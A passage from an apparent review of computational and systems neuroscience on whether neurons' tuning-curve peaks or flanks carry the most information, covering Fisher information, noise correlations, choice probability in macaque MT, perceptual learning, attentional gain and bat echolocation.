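Lenninger and colleagues distinguish local errors, which are small misjudgements around the true input, from catastrophic errors, in which the responses happen to resemble those to a completely different input. Fisher information measures only the local errors. Catastrophic errors become negligible with enough spikes, but they can dominate when each neuron fires only one or two.

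Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002), in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding*, concluded that Fisher information is a valid measure of precision only if the range of expected spike counts is large enough, which depends on both the firing rate and the counting time. But counting time only scales the Poisson formula for Fisher information, so maximizing it gives the same code for 10 milliseconds as for 10 seconds.

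Choosing the width of response curves by Fisher information can make them far too narrow. In Bethge (2003), *Codes and Goals of Neuronal Representations*, 100 neurons with bell-shaped curves cover a range of length 1, and each fires one spike on average at its peak. Fisher information gives a standard deviation of 0.004 and a predicted mean squared error of 0.00002. The lowest achievable error is ten times the predicted one and requires curves ten times as wide. For 10 neurons, Fisher information gives a width of 0.045, but the optimum is 0.11.

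Berens, Ecker and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited*, asked how often an ideal observer would confuse two orientations, from nearly identical to far apart. The curves that maximise Fisher information are so narrow that only about three neurons respond to any orientation, however many neurons the population has. This makes the population excellent at fine discrimination, but it keeps making errors on easy, coarse ones. When two orientations are far apart, the observer must tell which of two groups of three neurons is active against background firing, and three neurons may not fire enough in 10 milliseconds to settle it. Adding neurons doesn't help, because the curves that maximise Fisher information then become narrower still.

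These results concern the design of a population, but Fisher information misses the peak's advantage for the same reason. Whether a strong response stands out from the background greatly affects coarse discrimination but hardly affects Fisher information.

Fisher information can also mislead about a single curve. The error on a flat stretch depends on the stretch's length, and it cannot be much larger than the observer's initial uncertainty if the observer uses what is known about the inputs. Yet Bethge points out that Fisher information is zero there, which seems to imply an unlimited error. Conversely, a narrow symmetric bell in the middle of the range can have very high Fisher information on its flanks, but an observer of that unit alone cannot improve on the mean squared error of always guessing the middle, because each response is equally compatible with an input to the left and one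 to the right.

### Noise that units share

Butts and Goldman caution that a large population of neurons might behave like a small one, because adding neurons may not average away noise that they share. The number of neurons behind a decision is also uncertain, and they cite estimates from four to more than 100.

For example, N units might all have noise with a standard deviation σ and a correlation c between every pair. The variance of their average response is

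σ² · (c + (1 − c)/N)

which approaches cσ² as N grows, instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 units is as noisy as the average of about nine independent ones, and no number of units can do better than ten.

But an observer can read the population without averaging it. Yarrow and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all neurons share the same noise fluctuations. This preserves the pattern of activity across the population, so an observer can read the input from the differences between neurons. In their simulations, equal correlations between all pairs of neurons slightly increased the information, while correlations between neurons with similar preferred directions reduced it. If several neurons that prefer directions to the left all fire a few extra spikes, the result looks like an input further to the left. The loss was greatest when the correlations extended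 over the same range as the response curves.

The same simulations tested whether shared noise restores the peak's advantage. Noise correlations among similar neurons moved the marginal SSI towards the peak, so a population needed more neurons before the flanks became more informative than the peak. Correlations that were equal across all neurons moved it towards the flanks. With correlations of up to 0.3, both effects were small compared with those of noise level and population size, and the guideline of about 50 neurons still held.

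Yarrow and colleagues did not test the most damaging kind of shared noise, which exactly imitates a change in the input. Suppose that the input itself jitters from trial to trial, with a standard deviation κ, before any unit responds to it. If the jitter is small compared with the width of the curves, the population's Fisher information falls from J to

J / (1 + κ²J)

which can never exceed 1/κ², however many units there are. With a jitter of 2°, the 36 units in the previous section's example would have a threshold of 2.4° instead of 1.4°. Four times as many units would reach only 2.1°.

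This cap limits the total information, but the flanks remain more informative than the peak, because jitter reduces each added unit's contribution by about the same factor wherever the input lies on its curve. In the example, that factor is nine. Only jitter comparable to the width of the curve would make neighbouring inputs so hard to separate that coarse differences mattered more. Butts and Goldman did see the most informative region shift to the peak in a single neuron when the added noise came from uncertainty about the stimulus.

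Shared noise can change which code is better at short times. Berens and colleagues simulated correlations that grow with the neurons' firing rates. These correlations gave higher Fisher information than either independent noise or equal correlations. But an ideal observer with less than about 50 to 100 milliseconds of neural activity did worse with them than with independent noise.

Many researchers still treat noise as independent across neurons. *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, a study of macaque V1, does so when calculating Fisher information. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* describes an alternative for neurons recorded at the same time. The method fits the best linear estimate of the stimulus to their joint responses and takes the inverse of the estimate's variance, which includes the effect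 of any shared noise.

### A rule for finding the informative part

If a task has only a few inputs, the most informative part of the response curve depends on how far apart the two closest inputs are. The flanks are most informative when those inputs are less than a flank width apart. If they are further apart, the most informative part is the peak of a bell-shaped curve, or one end of the flank of a monotonic curve.

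If any input is possible, whether the peak carries more information than the slope depends on noise and population size, which both affect the discrimination threshold. Butts and Goldman published the curves and noise levels of the single neurons they modelled, which is enough to calculate the threshold on the flank and compare it with the flank's width.

| Neuron | Threshold on the flank | Flank width | Ratio | Best-encoded stimulus |
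|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model neuron, low noise | 1.9° | 49° | 4% | Flanks |
| Cricket neuron, measured noise | 3.4° | 50° | 7% | Flanks |
| V1 neuron, three times the average rate | 3.2° | 37° | 9% | Flanks, narrowly |
| V1 neuron, average rate | 5.5° | 37° | 15% | Peak |
| Model neuron, four times the noise | 7.5° | 49° | 15% | Peak |
| Cricket neuron, three times the noise | 10° | 50° | 20% | Peak |

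The peak carries more information than the flanks when the threshold exceeds roughly a tenth of the flank width. Yarrow and Seriès illustrate this with a single neuron that fits the pattern. Its threshold is 12% of its flank width, and its stimulus-specific information (SSI) is about equal at the peak and on the flanks.

For a neuron in a population, the relevant threshold is the combined threshold of all the units the observer reads. In the four-neuron simulations, the maximum of the marginal SSI moved to the peak when this threshold reached between a sixth and a third of the flank width, depending on the background firing and the noise. This limit is looser than for a single neuron, but populations reach low thresholds easily. If the observer counts spikes for a full second, the 36 independent units in the earlier example have a threshold of 1.4°, or 4% of their flank width, and the flanks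 are clearly more informative. If the observer counts for only 40 milliseconds, the whole population fires about eight spikes and the threshold rises to 21% of the flank width, so either the flanks or the peak could be more informative.

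## Do perceptual decisions rely on neurons tuned away from the target?

The visual cortex can hold far more information about a stimulus than the animal's behaviour shows. World Wide's *Downstream Decoders*, a talk abstract, describes simultaneous recordings from up to 50,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Responses in V1 were precise enough to give an orientation threshold of 0.35°, almost 100 times smaller than the thresholds mice showed in behavioural tests. The flanks could therefore carry most of the information about small differences without the brain using it. Testing whether the brain does use it requires experiments that link particular neurons to decisions.

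### Weakening chosen neurons by adaptation

People can distinguish gratings whose orientations differ by only 0.3° to 0.5°, although single cells in the visual cortex respond to a range of 10° to 25°. In 1985, Regan and Beverley tested which cells make this possible. They had observers look at a high-contrast grating for a while, which makes neurons tuned to its orientation respond less (adaptation). The observers then either detected a faint test grating or judged a small difference in orientation.

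Adapting to a grating parallel to the test grating made detection worse but improved discrimination. If both tasks depended on the most active neurons, it should have harmed both. Discrimination got worse when the test gratings were tilted about 10° to 20° from the adapting one, and at those angles detection was almost unaffected. This is roughly what we would expect from the slope argument, because the test grating falls on the flank of the tuning curve of a neuron tuned 15° away from it.

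Regan and Beverley explained the results with models that compare the responses of differently tuned elements. Such a comparison would also explain why their observers did not mistake a change in contrast for a change in orientation. Higher contrast raises the responses of neurons on both sides of the test orientation, whereas a tilt raises some and lowers others.

Hol and Treue found a similar pattern for motion in 2001. As Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) describe it in *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*, adapting to a direction impaired detection most when the test moved in the same direction, but impaired fine discrimination most when the adapting direction was well to the side of the test direction. Jazayeri and Movshon add that such results are hard to interpret because adaptation may act at several stages of visual processing, and can shift a neuron's response curve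 and change its variability as well as weaken its responses. The experimenter therefore doesn't know exactly which neurons adaptation has impaired, or by how much.

### Choice probability

Recording from neurons while an animal makes decisions avoids that uncertainty. Much of this work concerns the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5), a part of the primate visual cortex where most neurons are tuned to the direction of motion.

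In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues recorded from 299 MT neurons in four macaques. On each trial, a monkey watched a field of dots for two seconds. A percentage of the dots, called the coherence, moved together, and the rest appeared at random positions. The coherent dots moved in either the recorded neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets.

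At low coherence, the monkey gave different answers to the same stimulus on different trials, and the neuron's firing varied too. Choice probability measures whether the two varied together. It is the chance that, for the same stimulus, the neuron fired more on a trial when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a trial when it chose the opposite direction. A value of 0.5 means that firing and choice are unrelated, and a value of 1 means that the neuron always fired more when the monkey chose the preferred direction.

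Choice probability averaged about 0.55. Neurons fired roughly 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. The effect remained when the experimenters repeated exactly the same dot pattern, so random differences between the patterns did not cause it. For 45 neurons, they also rotated the axis of motion by about 90° so that both directions drove the neuron similarly. Choice probability fell but stayed above 0.5.

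More sensitive neurons had higher choice probabilities. The correlation between choice probability and a neuron's threshold was −0.33 overall, but close to zero in two of the four monkeys.

These were coarse discriminations, and neurons tuned to the target directions distinguished them very well. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) had found that a typical single MT neuron, tested with motion along its preferred axis, was about as sensitive as the monkey. Results were similar for motion detection. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* (Krug, Curnow and Parker, 2016) describes an experiment by Bosking and Maunsell in which monkeys reported when dots began to move coherently. A measure similar to choice probability was highest for neurons tuned near the direction of motion and fell steadily for neurons tuned further away.

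### Nearby directions in the same area

In 2005, Purushothaman and Bradley recorded from MT while monkeys distinguished between similar directions of motion. The monkeys' thresholds were about 1° to 2°, and Krug and colleagues report that very few neurons came near that. Choice probability was small but significantly above chance, and was again higher in the more sensitive neurons. According to Jazayeri and Movshon, the neurons that best predicted the monkeys' choices preferred directions quite far from both alternatives.

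Purushothaman and Bradley concluded that the decisions must draw on a large, diffuse pool that includes neurons responding only weakly to the stimulus, with the sensitive ones contributing more. The pool has to be larger than in the coarse task. Halving a threshold takes four times as many independent neurons, so neurons with thresholds three times the monkey's would have to work in groups of at least nine, and those with thresholds ten times the monkey's in groups of 100. An observer who also includes insensitive neurons at full weight needs still more neurons.

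Krug and colleagues explain a limitation of this experiment. The stimuli stayed the same while the recorded neurons varied, so a neuron's preferred direction determined both how strongly it fired and how well its responses distinguished the stimuli. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of firing strength from that of sensitivity.

Krug and colleagues separated a neuron's sensitivity from its level of firing. Two macaques judged which way a transparent cylinder made of dots was rotating, which depended on whether the dots moving one way appeared nearer or further than those moving the other way. On half the trials, the dots moved along the neuron's preferred axis. On the rest, the experimenters tilted the cylinder by 20° to 80°, which made the neuron fire much less but didn't change the question. Many neurons remained sensitive to the depth difference despite firing less,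 and choice probability was correlated with this sensitivity, not with the level of firing. However, a neuron could be informative about both versions of the cylinder while its relation to the monkey's choices differed greatly between them, so sensitivity alone evidently doesn't determine which neurons matter for the decision.

Sensitivity also mattered in MSTd, an area that responds to the patterns of visual motion an animal sees as it moves. In *Spiral motion selective neurons in area MSTd contribute to judgments of heading*, Xu, Wallisch and Bradley (2014) had two macaques judge whether a simulated heading lay to the left or right of a reference heading, mostly at differences of a few degrees. One example neuron responded best to headings about 30° to the right, so both headings fell on the flank of its tuning curve. Across 163 neurons, choice probability was strongly related to sensitivity.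 This held for neurons tuned to expanding, rotating or spiral motion. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* reports a comparable result in MT. Monkeys judged whether overlapping patterns moved as one or separately, and the units most closely related to their perception were those whose preferred directions made them most sensitive to the cues.

### One decoding rule for both tasks

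Jazayeri and Movshon showed in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations* that a brain could read the same population of neurons in one way for both coarse and fine tasks, even if it relied on neurons tuned to the target for coarse tasks and on neurons tuned to either side of it for fine ones.

In their model, the brain calculates how likely each possible direction θ is, given the spike counts nᵢ of all the neurons. If the neurons fire independently with Poisson noise, and their average responses add up to the same total for every direction, then apart from a constant

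log L(θ) = Σ nᵢ · log fᵢ(θ)

where fᵢ is the response curve of neuron i. Each spike adds an amount that depends on the curve of the neuron that fired it. For a bell-shaped curve typical of MT, log fᵢ(θ) is a cosine, k · cos(θ − θᵢ), plus a constant, where θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction and k is larger for narrower curves.

To choose between two directions, the model compares their log likelihoods. The difference is

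k · Σ nᵢ · [cos(θ₁ − θᵢ) − cos(θ₂ − θᵢ)]

If m is the direction halfway between the alternatives and Δ = θ₁ − θ₂ is the angle between them, the expression in square brackets equals 2 · sin(Δ/2) · sin(θᵢ − m). The weights therefore follow the same sine curve in every task. They are zero for neurons tuned to m and largest for neurons tuned 90° to either side of m.

When the alternatives are left and right, the midpoint is up, and the neurons tuned to left and right have the largest weights. They also fire the most, so they dominate the decision. When the alternatives are only 12° apart, each is 6° from the midpoint. Neurons tuned to one of them still fire strongly, but their weight is only a tenth of the maximum. Neurons tuned much further away barely fire, so the neurons that contribute most on average are those with the stimulus on their flanks, as in the earlier population of 36 units. This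 agrees with Butts and Goldman's simulations of two-choice tasks, but here the shift from peak to flank follows from the decoding rule.

Jazayeri and Movshon acknowledge that real neurons don't fire independently. They left correlations out of the decoding rule because correlations vary with the stimulus, so the brain would already have to know the stimulus to correct for them.

### Adding motion too faint to notice

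Jazayeri and Movshon then tested the predicted weights in people, again using moving dots. In the coarse task, observers chose between left and right. In the fine task, they chose between 10° left and 10° right of straight up. On most trials, a few extra dots moved together in some other direction. The researchers set the strength of this hidden motion for each person so that accuracy at detecting it in a preliminary test was close to chance, at no more than 60% correct. Three people did each task, one person did both, and each completed about 5,000 trials per experiment. The researchers excluded another observer who had noticed the weak motion.

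The hidden motion biased people toward one answer without changing their overall accuracy. In the coarse task, it had the most effect when its direction was close to left or right and almost none when it was vertical. In the fine task, it had the most effect when its direction was 30° to 60° from straight up, where it biased answers more than equally strong motion in the target directions would have.

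The directions were 30° apart, so the experiment could not locate the maximum any more precisely. Observers also differed, and for two of them the effect in the fine task extended to motion 80° from the nearer target. The decoding model had predicted a maximum somewhat further from the boundary than 30° to 60°. Jazayeri and Movshon suggest that their observers used neurons with narrower response curves than the model assumed.

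A more basic difficulty is that the experimenters controlled the directions of the dots, not which neurons responded, and each direction excites a wide range of neurons. Suppose the brain used only neurons tuned to the two target directions and subtracted one group's response from the other's. If their response curves were bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 40°, hidden motion 40° from straight up would change the difference about 2.5 times as much as equally strong motion in one of the target directions. Target-tuned neurons alone could therefore produce the pattern found in the fine task, because the hidden motion falls on the flanks of their response curves.

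Jazayeri and Movshon consider and reject this interpretation, partly because it would waste information and partly because Purushothaman and Bradley's recordings contradict it. Those are reasonable grounds, but they come from outside the experiment. The experiment itself shows that signals from directions well away from the targets affect fine judgements most, but it does not identify which neurons carry those signals.

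### An illusion caused by fine judgements

If the brain gives extra weight to neurons tuned away from the boundary, people might also see motion as further from the boundary than it is. Jazayeri and Movshon tested this with six people in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*. A bar at the edge of the display marked the boundary, and dots moved for one second in a direction within 22° of it. The observers reported whether the motion was clockwise or counterclockwise of the boundary. On about 30% of trials, chosen unpredictably, they then rotated a line to match the direction they had seen.

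The subjects' clockwise and counterclockwise answers showed no systematic bias, but they set the line too far from the boundary, on the side they had just chosen. The error was larger when fewer dots moved together and when the true direction was closer to the boundary. Jazayeri and Movshon reproduced these errors by multiplying the noisy sensory evidence by a weighting curve with a peak on either side of the boundary. One curve per person was enough to fit all the directions and coherence levels.

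In a control experiment, two other people made a coarse judgement about similar stimuli, reporting whether the dots moved towards the bar or away from it. Their estimates shifted slightly towards the bar. Since the same motion produced different errors in the two tasks, Jazayeri and Movshon argue that the errors arise when the brain decodes the neurons' responses, not in the responses themselves.

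They also considered whether people were only making the line match the answer they had just given. A simple bias like this would not depend on the strength and direction of the motion, and they argue that any more complex bias would have to involve much the same calculation as their model.

But a calculation that gives flanking neurons no special role can produce the illusion. Suppose that observers treat "clockwise" as settled, rule out every counterclockwise direction, and report the average of the remaining directions. If the motion is exactly at the boundary and the sensory noise has a standard deviation of 10°, their average estimate would be 8° away from the boundary, or 16° with twice the noise. After a coarse judgement, ruling out the opposite direction would hardly affect the estimate. Although the illusion is good evidence that a decision can change a later report of what someone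 saw, it is weak evidence about which neurons the decision used.

### Shared noise

The argument that flanking neurons drive fine decisions therefore depends heavily on the recordings, which rely on choice probability. A high choice probability doesn't prove that a neuron contributes to a decision. Neurons share some of their noise, so a neuron that doesn't contribute can still predict choices because its firing rises and falls with that of neurons that do.

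*A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* cites measured correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between pairs of neurons. Suppose a monkey compares the average responses of two pools of 100 neurons, neurons within a pool have a noise correlation of 0.15, and nothing else adds noise to the decision. With an ambiguous stimulus, each neuron in the pools would have a choice probability of about 0.63. A neuron that was equally correlated with the members of one pool but had no influence on the decision would have a choice probability of about 0.62. An experimenter would need an enormous number of trials to tell the two kinds of neuron apart.

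Shared noise also affects estimates of how many neurons a decision uses. An early estimate for coarse motion tasks assumed independent neurons. According to the same work on micro-pools, allowing for the measured correlations raises that estimate to between 50 and 100 neurons.

This objection may weaken claims about individual neurons more than claims about whether decisions rely on peak or flanking neurons. Noise correlations tend to be strongest between neurons with similar preferred directions. If a flanking neuron plays no part in the decision, its choice probability therefore most likely comes from its correlation with other flanking neurons that do.

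### Feedback from the decision

A neuron's firing could also reflect feedback from a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Britten and colleagues argued against this because the difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant. They expected feedback to build up gradually as the monkey decided.

Later recordings suggest that the origin of these signals depends on the area. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, compared MSTd, the area studied in Xu and colleagues' heading experiment, with the ventral intraparietal area. Neurons in the two areas had similar response curves during the task, but the curves mainly reflected sensory input in MSTd and the monkey's choice in the ventral intraparietal area. In the ventral intraparietal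 area, a neuron's tuning to the stimulus did not predict its choice signals.

The evidence from MT is less reassuring. Levi, Zhao and colleagues (*Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, 2023) trained two macaques to give more weight to different parts of a motion stimulus and recorded from groups of MT neurons. Some of the choice-related activity did not fit the idea that the rest of the brain simply reads the direction of motion from MT. Zhao, Yates and colleagues (*Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, 2020) used fluctuations shared across simultaneously recorded neurons to separate stimulus-driven activity from choice-correlated activity. They call the meaning of choice-correlated activity "quite ambiguous" when researchers look at neurons one at a time.

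A better analysis might help separate the neurons' influence on the decision from the decision's influence on the neurons. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, point out that most studies describe each neuron with a single choice probability. They derive how the relation between activity and choice should change with the stimulus when signals flow both to and from the decision.

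### The eye movement used to answer

In most of these experiments, the monkey answers by moving its eyes. Laamerad, Liu and Pack found that much of the choice probability in MT can reflect this movement (*Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, preprint, August 2023).

They trained two monkeys to report the direction of motion by looking that way, and divided 129 recording sites into two groups. At congruent sites, choosing the neurons' preferred direction meant looking towards their receptive field, the region of the visual scene to which they respond, while at incongruent sites it meant looking away. The mean choice probability was 0.527 at congruent sites and 0.488 at incongruent ones, although the two groups were equally informative about the motion.

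Training had created the difference. When the monkeys had practised only with drifting gratings, both groups had a mean of about 0.51. After some weeks of practice with moving dots, the means for the same kind of grating were 0.55 and 0.487. Temporarily silencing MT at that stage also made the monkeys look less often towards the part of the scene that the silenced neurons covered, so MT activity had come to influence the eye movement itself.

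This weakens Britten and colleagues' argument from timing. The difference between congruent and incongruent sites appeared at about the same time as the response to the stimulus, around 68 milliseconds after the stimulus began. An early choice signal can thus come from a learned association with an eye movement rather than from sensory noise that sways the decision.

But eye movements probably don't explain every choice probability. Dodd et al. (2001) used an ambiguous rotating cylinder and found an unusually high mean choice probability of 0.67 in MT, which they could not attribute to eye movements, behavioural biases or attention to a location. Eye movements alone also seem unlikely to make choice probability increase with sensitivity. In Laamerad and colleagues' data, the eye-movement effect depended on the position of the receptive field, and the two groups of sites were equally sensitive.

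### Evidence from neurons and evidence from behaviour

The case for target-tuned neurons in coarse discrimination does not depend on choice probability, because those neurons are sensitive enough to do the task and stimulating them changes decisions. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) applied weak electrical currents to groups of MT neurons while monkeys judged whether motion was in the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one. The stimulation affected both what the monkeys chose and how quickly they chose it. This establishes that MT can influence the decision, although nobody knows exactly how the current changes activity across MT or what the monkey sees.

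For fine discrimination, the most direct evidence is Purushothaman and Bradley's finding that choices were most closely related to neurons tuned well away from both alternatives. The correlation holds, but because neurons share noise, it doesn't establish that any particular neuron contributed to the choices. Feedback or eye movements could also account for part of the effect. The relation between choice probability and neuronal sensitivity is better supported because it also appears in the heading and cylinder tasks, though feedback sent mainly to the most informative neurons could produce it too.

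The adaptation, hidden-motion and illusion experiments measured only what people reported. In the adaptation and hidden-motion experiments, fine judgements were most vulnerable to interference from directions or orientations away from the target. This conclusion about behaviour does not depend on what choice probability means. Attributing the effect to particular neurons, however, requires assumptions about how the stimuli affect the cortex. Researchers could test those assumptions directly by silencing MT neurons tuned 30° to 60° from the boundary and comparing the effect on fine judgements with that of silencing neurons tuned to the targets.

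## Do learning, attention and active sensing make use of slopes?

If fine judgements depend on the flanks of response curves, a nervous system that gets better at them should either change the flanks or make more use of them. Practice might steepen the curves at the practised stimulus. Attention might amplify neurons that have the target on a flank. An animal that emits its own signals might aim the steep edge of those signals at the object it is locating. The evidence is strongest for the sonar of one bat species and most disputed for learning, because neurons can improve in other ways.

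### Practice and steeper curves

With practice, people and monkeys become better at telling similar orientations apart, often only near the orientation they practised. A neuron could contribute to the improvement if its curve became steeper at that orientation or its responses became less noisy. The neuron might also stay the same while the rest of the brain learns to use its responses better.

In 2001, Schoups and colleagues trained monkeys to identify an orientation and compared trained V1 neurons with untrained ones. Response curves were steeper at the practised orientation after training, but only in the neurons best placed to signal that orientation, which are tuned somewhat to one side of it. The curves had not changed at orientations the monkeys had not practised. The slope argument predicts both the steepening and which neurons should show it.

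Ghose and colleagues (2002), in *Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2*, found hardly any such change. Their monkeys practised for more than six months with stimuli at one place in the visual field, and reached much better thresholds than untrained monkeys or people. In both V1 and V2, the next visual area, neurons covering the practised location were almost indistinguishable from neurons covering a location on the other side, except that slightly fewer of them preferred orientations near the practised one. In the researchers' models, the monkeys could have improved by pooling the unchanged signals in a way that suited the task.

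Comparing two locations is not a decisive test, because the monkeys' improvement was not very specific to location and the comparison would miss any change that neurons at both locations shared. But the improvement was specific to orientation, and Ghose and colleagues found no difference between orientations large enough to explain that. The slight shortage of neurons tuned to the practised orientation is less of a problem for the slope argument, since those neurons contribute little to fine discrimination around that orientation.

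In *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018) recorded from the same electrodes throughout training, which avoided comparing different groups of neurons. Two monkeys judged whether a test pattern had a higher or lower contrast than a sample at 30%. The electrodes, in the mid-level visual area V4, picked up small clusters of neurons whose responses mostly rise with contrast. Over 21 days of recording in one monkey and 25 in the other, the average curve became steeper at 30% contrast. The range between the lowest and highest responses did not change consistently, and orientation tuning did not change. The clusters' activity also predicted the monkeys' choices better after training.

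This is good evidence that a monotonic curve can steepen where a task requires it, but it does not establish that steepening is the main cause of the improvement. Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025), in *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, argue that the main cause is that responses become less variable. They trained an artificial image network to discriminate orientations, and tuning curves sharpened modestly in four of its five layers. The average responses to the two orientations did not move further apart in any layer, but the scatter around them shrank in all five. The same explanation fitted brain scans of people who had learned to discriminate directions of motion, and recordings from monkey V4 during contrast learning.

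The two accounts are compatible, because a curve can steepen while a fall in noise lowers the threshold more than the steepening does. Sanayei and colleagues attribute most of the population's improvement to individual clusters carrying more information, which could come from steeper curves or less noise.

Steepening also occurs outside the monkey visual system. *Learning-Induced Improvement in Encoding and Decoding of Specific Movement Directions by Neurons* reports that cells in the primary motor cortex that gained information about direction during learning also developed steeper tuning curves at the learned direction. According to Max Planck Neuroscience, tree shrews that learned to distinguish two images with slightly different orientations developed more distinct patterns of V1 activity for them. The study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference*, links the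 improvement to changes in the tuning of task-relevant neurons. It also reports that these changes persisted and biased the animals' later performance in predictable ways, so tuning neurons for one judgement may impair others.

*Conditioning sharpens the spatial representation of rewarded stimuli* found the opposite in mice. V1 neurons tuned 10° to 30° away from the trained orientation developed broader curves and responded more strongly to that orientation. Broadening usually makes a flank shallower. If a neuron is tuned 20° away and its curve widens from 20° to 25° without growing taller, its Fisher information at the trained orientation falls by about half, assuming Poisson noise. However, the mice were learning which location brought a reward, and a stronger response may have been more useful for that than a steeper curve.

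### Amplifying neurons beside the target

Attention can change neurons' responses within a second, without any lasting change in tuning. In the simplest account, the feature-similarity gain model, attending to a feature multiplies the responses of the neurons tuned to it. In 2007, Navalpakkam and Itti proposed that attention should instead increase the gain of the neurons that best separate the target from its surroundings.

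Suppose a target is 10° away from a distractor, and units have the same tuning width and peak as the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 20° and a peak of 40 spikes. A unit tuned to the target fires about 5 more spikes for the target than for the distractor. A unit tuned 15° beyond the target, on the side away from the distractor, fires about 12 more, so amplifying it helps more. If the distractor is 80° away, the unit tuned to the target shows the largest difference, and both proposals favor amplifying it.

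In 2009, Scolari and Serences reported behavioural evidence that people amplify off-target neurons during fine discriminations. Behaviour alone can't establish which neurons attention amplified, so Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, recorded from 113 neurons in area MT of two macaques. Each neuron's receptive field contained two patches of dots moving in directions 120° apart. The monkey kept its gaze on a small spot and attended either to that spot or to one of the patches, waiting for the patch to turn by 45° or speed up briefly. The researchers rotated both directions together in steps of 30° and compared each neuron's responses between the two attention conditions.

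Attention strengthened the response to the attended patch and weakened the response to the other. Across the 89 neurons with suitable curves, the gain was greatest in those tuned about 42° away from the attended direction, on the side further from the distractor. A model that let the gain peak anywhere fitted the data significantly better than one that fixed the peak at the attended direction.

The neurons varied a lot around that average. Kozyrev and colleagues sorted 74 neurons into three clusters. The gain peaked roughly at the target in 30 neurons, on the side away from the distractor in 27, and on the side towards it in 17. The researchers attribute the clusters to changes in the monkeys' strategy between sessions. Pairs of neurons recorded at the same time did tend to fall in the same or neighbouring clusters, but there were only 13 pairs. The monkeys also tended to do better when the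 gain peaked further from the distractor, though the differences were not statistically significant.

The purpose of the off-target gain is also unclear. The neurons' tuning curves had a median standard deviation of 45° when only one patch was moving. With curves that wide, the neurons that best separate the target direction from a distractor 120° away are tuned within a few degrees of the target, so the distractor does not explain an offset of 42°. The 45° turn explains it better, because it changes responses most in neurons tuned about 25° or 70° from the original direction. But about a third of the data came from changes in speed, and those results were no different. If the monkeys knew which kind of change to expect, the slope argument does not obviously explain why off-target neurons were amplified when only the speed would change.

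### Coarse and fine judgements of colour

Schulz, Bartsch and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel gain modulation mechanisms set the resolution of color selectivity*, tested whether off-target gain depends on the difficulty of the judgement. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Participants decided whether two circles had the same colour. One was always pure red or pure green, and the other either matched it or was one to four steps closer to purple or turquoise. The steps were larger in some blocks of trials than in others.

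With intermediate steps, the response in higher-level visual cortex peaked about 200 milliseconds after the circles appeared and was greatest when the second circle was two steps from the target colour. Mid-level visual cortex responded most to the target colour itself. When the researchers doubled the step size, both levels responded most to the target colour. When they halved it, the off-target response in higher-level cortex rose to 2.4 times the response to the target colour, compared with an average of 1.4 times for intermediate steps. No such pattern appeared in V1, or when participants ignored the colours and judged which circle was higher.

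The switch between coarse and fine judgements is the most direct evidence for the slope argument. Schulz and colleagues suggest the brain needs both kinds of gain because easy and hard comparisons are mixed within a block. A unit tuned two steps from the target helps separate the target from a colour one step away, but responds equally to the target and a colour four steps away.

One result fits less well: in the experiment that included fine steps, the strongest off-target response in the intermediate blocks moved from two steps to three, although the colours were the same as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that the finer blocks changed how participants perceived the distances between colours. They also considered whether the strongest response simply marked the border between red and purple. Participants placed that border between the first and second steps, but the strongest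 response did not stay near it across the experiments. MEG combines the activity of very many neurons, so the study can't establish how individual neurons were tuned.

In visual search, people may simply look for whatever is bluer, or redder, than the other items, rather than amplify the most informative neurons. *Top-down modulation of gaze capture* tested this with distractors that matched the target only in this relative sense. Such a distractor attracted people's gaze most strongly even when its colour was too far from the target for optimal gain to explain it. Both accounts predict attraction to an exaggerated version of the target, so that attraction is weak evidence for off-target gain. The MT recordings are less open to this objection because they measured the gain of individual neurons.

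### Bats that aim the edge of their sonar beam

An echolocating bat emits a beam of sound that is loudest along its axis and fainter to either side, so plotting loudness against angle gives a bell shape. This curve describes the signal rather than a neuron's response, but the same argument applies. A small sideways movement changes the echo most when the target lies on the steep edge of the curve, and whether the echo gets louder or fainter indicates the direction of the movement.

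In 2010, Yovel and colleagues reported that Egyptian fruit bats locate a target with the edge of their sonar beam rather than its centre. Six bats learned to land on a sphere in complete darkness, while 20 microphones around the room measured the shape and direction of each click. These bats click in pairs, with one click pointing left and the other right. As a bat approached, it centred the pair on the sphere, so that the sphere lay near the steepest part of each beam. Half a second before landing, 80% of the pairs were centred to within 15°. The researchers calculated that, with this aim, Fisher information peaks in the direction of the target.

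The bats used a maximum of the beam's slope, but not the highest one, because the beams were asymmetrical and steeper on the side facing away from the target.

Aiming off-axis reduces the echo by 6 decibels, to about a quarter of its energy, and shortens the range at which a bat can detect the target by about 16%. Yovel and colleagues made the weaker echo a greater problem by placing a large reflecting board 50 to 80 cm behind the sphere, where its echoes interfered with those from the sphere. Some bats then changed their aim about a second before landing and pointed both clicks almost straight at the target. This control shows that these bats could have aimed the peak at the target all along.

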